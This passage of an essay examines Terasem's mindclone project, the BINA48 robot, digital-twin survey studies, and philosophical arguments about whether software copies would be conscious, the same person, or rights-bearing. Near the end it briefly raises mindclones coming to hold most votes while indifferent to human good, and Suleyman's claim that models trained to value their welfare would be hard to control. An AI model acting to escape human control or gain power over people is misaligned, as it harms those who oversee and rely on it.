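Terasem tried out the idea on a robot before mindware existed. In 2007, Martine Rothblatt commissioned Hanson Robotics, a company that makes lifelike robot heads, to build one modelled on her wife, Bina. She named it BINA48, after a fictional computer that had gone to court in Terasem's mock trials. Hanson released the robot in 2010. It is a head and shoulders with rubber skin, motors for facial expressions, cameras, speech recognition and a chatbot. The builders based its memories and opinions on roughly 100 hours of interviews with Bina Rothblatt.

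Amy Harmon of *The New York Times* interviewed the robot that summer for *Making Friends With a Robot Named Bina48* (2010). The conversation kept going off track, though the robot occasionally gave an apt reply. When Harmon asked what it was like to be a robot, it answered that it had never been anything else. When Jon Ronson interviewed it for *The Guardian*, much of what it said was babble, but towards the end it talked clearly and accurately about Bina Rothblatt's brother. This shows that her memories were stored and that the software could sometimes retrieve them, as a searchable archive also can.

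BINA48 later attended a university course and helped to teach a class at the US Military Academy. These events were widely publicized, but they are poor evidence of a mind, since an institution can invite a chatbot to a class for many reasons. In 2019 the Finnish newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* reported that the robot had completed university courses but struggled with simple conversation.

The American artist Stephanie Dinkins, who began recording her *Conversations with Bina48* in 2014, learned more by returning to the same subjects. Dinkins and Bina Rothblatt are both Black, and Dinkins wanted to know what a robot modeled on a Black woman would say about race. She found its answers flat and thin. She put this down largely to its programmers, most of them white men, who meant well but had not thought enough about race. She later made her own talking AI, *Not the Only One*, from the stories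 of three generations of women in her family.

Her criticism applies to mindfiles generally. Bina Rothblatt presumably knows a lot about race that never reached the robot, because an interview covers what the interviewer thinks to ask, and the programmers decide how to use the answers. Even a hundred hours of recordings can miss a central part of someone's life. Bainbridge's questionnaires reduce the problem because many of their items come from thousands of survey responses, but somebody still had to select the items.

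The Foundation has since given BINA48 a large language model, and its conversation has become more fluent, but the experiment is now harder to interpret. A language model learns from an enormous amount of other people's writing, so a thoughtful answer about grief might owe nothing to Bina Rothblatt. To find out, researchers would have to ask new questions of the robot, the same model without her mindfile, and Rothblatt herself, then compare the answers. BINA48 is unusually well suited to such a test because Rothblatt is alive, but Terasem does not seem to have published one.

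Peter Sillen's documentary *Love Machina* (2024) portrays the couple and their hopes for the robot but does not test those hopes. Terasem still lists BINA48 on its website.

### Copies of a thousand people

Researchers outside Terasem, who were interested in surveys and social science, have run something much closer to a proper test of whether a record of a person can predict their answers. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person. The participants and their copies then took the same tests, including the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion for decades. The participants took the tests again two weeks later.

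The second sitting matters because people don't always give the same answers twice. Participants repeated about 81 percent of their survey answers, while the copies matched about 69 percent of the original answers. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the main result, that the copies were 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves. The copies did somewhat less well on personality scores and worse in games that involved money.

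Park and colleagues also made copies that had only basic facts such as age, sex, race and political views. These scored 71 percent on the same measure, so the two-hour interview added 14 points, and the rest of the score required little information specific to the person. No one has made this kind of comparison for BINA48, and Rothblatt's panel would not make one.

Toubia and colleagues (2025) collected more data per person for *Twin-2K-500*. About 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions over four sessions, and the last session repeated some earlier questions. Language-model "digital twins" built from the earlier answers matched about 72 percent of the answers to the repeated questions, while the participants matched about 82 percent of their own earlier answers. The ratio of the two figures, about 88 percent, is close to Park and colleagues' result.

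A larger set of tests on the same panel was much less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, ran 19 studies and compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only about 0.2, which, taken at face value, accounts for about 4 percent of the variation between people. The twins also varied less than the humans, and worked better for people who were educated, well-off and politically moderate.

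Both kinds of result can be right. If nine people in ten say yes to a question, a twin that always says yes will be 90 percent accurate but wrong about everyone who says no. Correlation measures how well the twin captures the ways someone differs from everyone else, which is what a mindfile is supposed to preserve. Peng, Gui and colleagues found that detailed personal data helped predict these relative differences but hardly improved predictions of individuals' exact answers.

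This result is mixed for Terasem. A short interview and a general-purpose model can do far more than LifeNaut's first avatars could, and newer models may do better. Joiners could fairly object that a few hours of survey answers are a poor substitute for Novoa's 600 hours of diaries and video, but someone would have to show that the extra hours help. The mega-study gives some reason to doubt that more answers of the same kind would be enough.

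### What a matching answer says about consciousness

If a future twin got everything right, the software would have captured the regularities in what a person says and chooses. That would be a remarkable achievement and very useful to the family, but it would not show that the software felt anything. A wife may be able to predict nearly all her husband's answers without having his experiences, and a statistical model can predict how someone will vote without having any experiences at all. Park and colleagues used one language model to simulate more than a thousand people, and their accuracy scores would be the same whether or not any of the simulations had a mind.

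The philosopher David Pearce put a stronger version of this objection to Terasem's colloquium in December 2025. According to the summary in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2026), he argued that today's AI systems can discuss consciousness more eloquently than most humans but have no inner life. His main reason is the binding problem, the question of how billions of separate events in the brain become one unified experience. Pearce thinks ordinary digital computers cannot create this unity, so even a complete simulation of a brain would not be conscious.

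Gregory Stock and others asked how anyone could know that a digital system wasn't conscious if it claimed to be and passed every available test. Pearce answered that behaviour would never be enough. He would want a direct functional link between the machine and a mind already known to be conscious, and he predicted that the link would show the machine was not conscious. He suggests that binding depends on quantum effects in the brain, which he admits is a conjecture with strong arguments against it. If he is wrong, digital minds may be possible, but behaviour would still be limited evidence of consciousness.

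Rothblatt anticipated some of this in 2007. She argued that courts and doctors already rely on psychologists to judge private mental states, such as whether a defendant knew right from wrong, and that their judgment is good enough. This works in court because everyone already accepts that the defendant has a mind, and the psychologist only has to assess its condition. A panel interviewing mindware would have to establish that there was a mind to assess, and clinical experience with human patients gives psychologists no special way to do that.

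## Would a mindclone be the same person?

Even if Pearce is wrong and software can be conscious, a mindclone might be a new person with a dead person's memories. Rothblatt argues in *Virtually Human* (2014) that it would be the same person, living in software.

The book treats the arrival of mindclones as close to certain and is mostly about how people should respond. In its synopsis, on the bookseller Powell's website, the publisher expected the first ones "in the next decade or two". Rothblatt said they were about twenty years away in an interview for Hiscott's *Martine Rothblatt explains the future of mindclones*. The first decade has passed without a mindclone, and the second ends in 2034. She also told Knowledge at Wharton that do-not-resuscitate orders would cover people's mindclones, probably by the end of the 2020s, which now looks unlikely.

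Rothblatt's forecast about demand has proved more accurate. She expected people to prefer software with a humanlike personality, and chatbots now converse far more fluently than anything on sale in 2014. But nobody has shown that any of them is conscious, let alone that one continues a particular person's life.

Kirkus Reviews called *Virtually Human* ingenious and thoughtful, though its reviewer found BINA48 not much more accomplished than Apple's Siri. The Escapist's reviewer, in *Would You Clone Your Mind to Live Forever?*, complained that Rothblatt relies heavily on analogy and raises good questions only to drop them. That is a fair complaint about her treatment of identity, where analogies do much of the work. Taken together with her articles and blog posts, the argument runs as follows:

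1. Consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on whether it consists of flesh.
2. A good mindfile holds enough of a person's organisation.
3. Mindware can turn that file into a working, conscious mind.
4. A person's identity is a pattern of thinking and feeling, and a pattern can exist in two places at once.
5. Therefore the mindclone is the person.

### From a brain to a working copy

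Gerald Edelman, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who turned to neuroscience, doubted that software could reproduce a mind. He argued that a computer follows instructions and works on inputs that someone has already coded, whereas a brain has to form its own categories from an unlabelled world. It does so by strengthening some groups of neurons over others as the body moves and acts. No two brains are wired alike, and none contains a program that an engineer could copy.

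Rothblatt dismisses the warning that the brain is not a computer. According to Kirkus Reviews, she argues that unless consciousness is mystical, it must come from the physical interaction of neurons. Edelman agreed that consciousness was physical. But a computer model of a physical process does not necessarily reproduce that process, just as a model of a stomach does not digest food.

The philosopher David Chalmers gives her better support in *Mind Uploading* (2014), where he imagines engineers replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with circuits that do exactly the same job, so that the patient behaves normally throughout. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded slowly, the patient would lose most of their experience while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe and concludes that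 consciousness would probably remain. He thinks simulated consciousness would be real consciousness, just as a simulated computer is a real computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

Chalmers's argument applies to a system that duplicates the brain part by part, which a mindclone would not do. Two systems can give the same answers while working quite differently inside, so Rothblatt could accept everything he says about neurons and still not know whether a mindclone would be conscious.

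She is also optimistic about what a mindfile contains. She told Hiscott that more than half of a typical American's memories and daily experiences already had digital copies. A phone may well have recorded where its owner was on most days of the year, but that record is very different from what the owner remembers about those days.

Rothblatt admits in her blog post *How Can a Mindclone Be an Exact Copy of a Person's Mind?* (2011) that it can't be. She thinks it would be enough for the mindclone to share the person's most important memories and habits of forgetting. Mindware would work out those habits from the mindfile. If someone talks in detail about last week's sports scores but only vaguely about last month's, the software would forget sports scores at a similar rate. The idea is clever, but it depends on what the person chose to talk about, and a man who never mentions his brother may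 have forgotten him or may think about him every day.

The book defines mindware, in a passage Hiscott quotes, as software that "thinks and feels the way a human mind does". A program that felt nothing would not qualify, so the definition leaves open whether anyone can write mindware or could tell if they had. Rothblatt replies on her blog that nobody can look directly into the mind of a spouse or a mother, yet we trust the evidence of their words and actions. But that trust rests partly on knowing that they have brains like ours.

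### Whether identity follows the pattern

Suppose mindware works and the mindclone is conscious. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Rothblatt offers a short proof that it would also be the original person. Let *a* be someone's identity, *b* the key memories and characteristic thought patterns that define it, and *c* a mindclone with those memories and patterns. If *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*.

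The rule is sound, but the proof uses "the same" in two senses. A mindclone may have the same memories as its original in the way that two copies of a novel have the same words, but the copies are still two objects. Chalmers makes this point with an imaginary twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kind of conscious states, but if somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. The right organisation may therefore make a mindclone conscious without making it the same person as its original.

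Rothblatt weakens the proof further when she says that the copy needn't be perfect, because identity is a "fuzzy cloud" that can be present in degrees. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, but the same isn't true of resemblance. Each photocopy of a photocopy looks much like the one before it, yet the hundredth may be unreadable.

Rothblatt compares mindclones to Yiddish books. Aaron Lansky set out as a student to rescue the books from dumpsters, and his team later digitised the collection, so the literature survived although the paper was crumbling. Digitising was enough because readers want the text, and any good copy has it. But a person doesn't exist only for other people. A family might be as happy with a mindclone of their grandmother as readers are with the digital copies, and she could still be dead.

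Another of her examples counts against her view. She points out that nobody doubts the identity of a patient with amnesia. But the patient has lost many of the memories that, on her account, define identity, while the living human being has clearly stayed the same.

Rothblatt's main argument compares having a mindclone to growing up. An adult has forgotten most of what happened to them as a teenager and may disagree with their teenage self about nearly everything, yet is still the same person. Rothblatt asks why, if one person can exist in different versions over time, they could not also exist in different places, with one version in flesh and another in software.

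This argument shows that survival can't require an exact copy, since everyone changes within a week, but it is a poor reason to think that the mindclone is you. The teenager became the adult as each day's mind grew out of the previous day's in one living body, whereas engineers would build a mindclone from things its original had said. The mindclone and its original could also exist at the same time, unlike the teenager and the adult, so they could dispute who owns a house or wonder which of them a gunman will shoot.

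The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks a person survives only if they keep the right pattern and follow a continuous path through space and time. Sending a file to a server doesn't take the person along such a path, so uploading makes at best a copy. She also denies that a mind could be a program. A program is abstract, like an equation, and equations don't think, so a mind could at most be something that runs a program.

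Others object that a person's stream of experience would not continue in the mindclone. Rothblatt claimed in *What Are Mindclones?* that people with mindclones would not experience the death of the body as their own death. One reader replied that his own experience would still have ended, and that a surviving double would not console him. Another asked whether he would see through four eyes if he stood next to his mindclone. If not, he argued, there would be two minds from the moment the copy started, before their lives had diverged.

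Rothblatt replied that people forget the vast majority of what they experience each day, so small differences in what a person and their mindclone see and hear hardly matter. She said she would be "completely indifferent" about whether a gunman shot her or her mindclone. But a headache hurts even if it is forgotten a week later, and whichever of the two was shot would feel the pain.

A better reply is that people survive dreamless sleep, which interrupts their stream of experience every night, so a gap in experience is not always fatal. But a sleeper wakes up in the same brain, while a mindclone would start on a computer.

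Chalmers leans towards thinking that people could survive uploading, but would hesitate to undergo a procedure that destroyed his brain. He is most confident about gradual replacement, perhaps one percent of the brain each month, because consciousness could continue throughout and no single step seems large enough to kill anyone. The closest equivalent in Rothblatt's plans is a mindclone that keeps going as the original person develops dementia. Nextgov's *Could We All Have Cyber Doppelgängers in the Future?* (2015) quotes her telling a forum held by *The Atlantic* that such software "will claim they are ourselves". But this mindclone would run alongside the failing brain, not gradually take over its activity.

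Philosophers are divided on this question, though Rothblatt has said that people who reject her view are making a logical error. In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, which Chalmers cites, 34 percent favoured psychological accounts of identity, which include hers, and 17 percent favoured biological ones. In the 2020 edition, about twice as many respondents said that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death as said it would be survival. A mindfile preserves much less than a brain emulation would.

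### An original who disagrees

A woman with Alzheimer's disease might want to stay at home while her mindclone, which dates from before her illness, thinks she should move into care. The Escapist's reviewer notes that Rothblatt raises this kind of conflict in the book but doesn't explore it.

If both of them are Ruth, then Ruth both wants and doesn't want to stay. Rothblatt (2012) doesn't see this as a problem. In *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person*, she observes that people are often "of two minds" yet "maintain the fiction of a singular, constant identity", and she thinks several versions of a person could do the same. But ordinary mixed feelings occur in one mind and usually end in one decision, whereas Ruth and her mindclone could decide differently and each hire a lawyer. It is also surprising that Rothblatt calls this identity a "fiction", since joiners spend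 hundreds of hours trying to preserve it.

Rothblatt expects a person and their mindclone to stay close by constantly updating a shared mindfile. The mindclone could load everything the person recorded, but a human brain can't load a file, so the person would have to hear about the mindclone's day the way they might hear about a sister's.

In her replies to readers, Rothblatt suggests a more consistent view, that the mindclone is part of you. Ruth would then consist of a flesh part and a software part, which could disagree. When her body died, she would lose one part and live on in the other. This avoids the contradiction but offers little comfort to the Ruth in the bed, who would not wake up as the software.

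### Two mindclones from one file

If Ruth's son and daughter each started a mindclone from the same mindfile after her death, neither mindclone would have a better claim to be Ruth. They could not both be strictly identical to her, because they would then be identical to each other, and one might take up chess while the other learned Portuguese.

Some philosophers hold that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely. Ruth's two mindclones continue her equally closely, and it would be strange if she could survive as one mindclone but died because a second was made. Derek Parfit, whose work Chalmers follows closely, thought that identity was not what mattered. On his approach, Ruth would be identical to neither mindclone but could have with both of them the relation that makes survival worth caring about. This is probably Terasem's best position, but it means giving up the claim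 that a mindclone is the same person as the original.

In *What Are Mindclones?*, Rothblatt insisted that one identity would always span both versions, even after years apart. She wrote that a friend would still recognise you after ten years in Ethiopia and again after another ten in China. But her example involves one traveller who has been to both countries, not two versions with separate experiences. By 2012 she allowed versions to separate through a "no fault" procedure modelled on divorce, once psychologists had certified that one of them was different enough to be a new person. She expected the vast majority to stay together. Two years later, Hiscott's article suggested that as many as half might separate.

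This procedure could settle who owns Ruth's house, but it is less useful for deciding what happened to Ruth, since nobody is born or dies on the day the certificate arrives. Criminal law would raise the same problem. According to The Escapist, Rothblatt wants deleting a mindclone to carry the same penalties as harming a mind in a human brain. If a grandson deleted one of Ruth's mindclones, a murder charge would need a victim, and the victim could hardly be Ruth if she were still running on another computer.

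### A thin file

Suppose a man leaves only forty photographs, some emails and a few questionnaire answers. Under the book's definition, mindware can use "sociocultural contextual information" as well as a person's digital footprints, so it could fill the gaps with what men of his age and background generally remember and believe. The digital-twin studies suggest that this could fool a casual acquaintance.

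The mindclone might then remember a childhood kitchen that never existed. Human memory also invents things, and Rothblatt could fairly reply that one false memory doesn't make anyone a different person. The bigger problem is that the same material would also suit the man's neighbour. If both men left equally thin mindfiles, mindware might produce almost the same mindclone from either. If identity follows the pattern, that mindclone would be the neighbour about as much as it would be the man.

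Rothblatt's fuzzy cloud allows for this, because each man could survive to a small extent, but it is hard to know what a dying person should hope for from that. Chalmers takes reconstruction from records seriously and thinks a superintelligent AI might come close to making a working duplicate of someone's brain. But the records he considers most promising include detailed brain images and extensive video. Even with those, he leaves open whether a reconstructed Einstein would be like Einstein waking from a long coma or only a copy.

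### What Terasem's documents promise

Terasem's documents are inconsistent about what a participant can expect. Rothblatt's 2012 paper on the mind-uploading experiment describes the software mind as a continuation of the person's identity, while the LifeNaut consent form refers to new, legally independent persons. The law can treat two things separately for practical reasons, so "legally independent" might be compatible with one shared identity, but "new" is harder to reconcile with that. If a mindclone is a new person, someone who fills in LifeNaut's questionnaires is preparing for a kind of descendant and will not survive their own death.

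The book defines a mindclone as "a software analog of a biological person's mind", which also sounds like something other than the person. In *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person*, Rothblatt accepts either description. A court could issue a birth certificate for someone new, or it could cancel the old death certificate, because death means that brain function has stopped irreversibly and mindware would have restarted the most important functions. She compares this to living with a mechanical heart, but a mechanical heart keeps a particular patient alive, and it is disputed whether mindware would do the same. The choice would also matter to Ruth's heirs, who might have to return her estate if she had never died.

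### Rights, and who counts as human

Rothblatt's case for rights is stronger than her case for identity and doesn't depend on it. She sometimes connects the two. In the forum remarks that Nextgov reported, she said that software continuations "will have a right to continue our activity as citizens", and in the book a person and their mindclone share one vote and one jury summons. But on her blog in 2010 she argued more broadly that people protect their own rights best by extending them to every being that values rights. She wrote that fighting conscious software would require a police state to find it, enslaving it would lead to revolts, and doing nothing would only postpone the problem. She also told Knowledge at Wharton that mental anguish is as bad in software as in flesh. Both arguments would apply equally to a mindclone that was a new person.

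Rothblatt (2009) compared software persons to immigrants, who could live and work in a country and gain citizenship through a "real-life test". She doesn't propose giving rights to every chatbot. She imagined a judge ordering a birth certificate for BINA48, which would make the robot a natural-born American. But she thought the law would not change until someone demonstrated consciousness in software, and no test of behaviour alone seems able to do that.

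Rothblatt also counts mindclones as human. In *Do We Need to Worry About Our Survival Versus the Mindclones?* (2010), she predicts that they will think of themselves as humans of a different race and will form a growing share of all citizens as people's minds outlive their bodies. On this view, software successors would continue humanity even if few people with bodies remained.

Rothblatt expects biological humans to be safe because people rarely kill their families, and mindclones would regard them as family. The Escapist's reviewer replied that in most American homicides where the relationship is known, the victim knew the killer. Rothblatt also argues that the two groups would have little to fight over, since "what is good for humans is pretty much irrelevant to mindclones". That indifference would be worrying in a group that would soon have most of the votes. And if mindclones turned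 out not to be conscious, a society that had gradually passed to them would still hold elections and birthday parties, but nobody would experience them.

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies disagreed publicly about the moral status of ordinary AI systems. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, warned in a 2025 essay against building AI that seems conscious, because people would then campaign for its rights and even citizenship. Anthropic, which is highly uncertain whether its Claude models have moral status, banned sustained and needless cruelty towards them from November 2026, according to a Business Standard report that October. Suleyman maintains that AIs do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he had called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", saying that models trained to think their welfare matters would be very hard to control. Like Suleyman, Rothblatt expects people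 to demand rights for software, but she wants the law to be ready to grant them.
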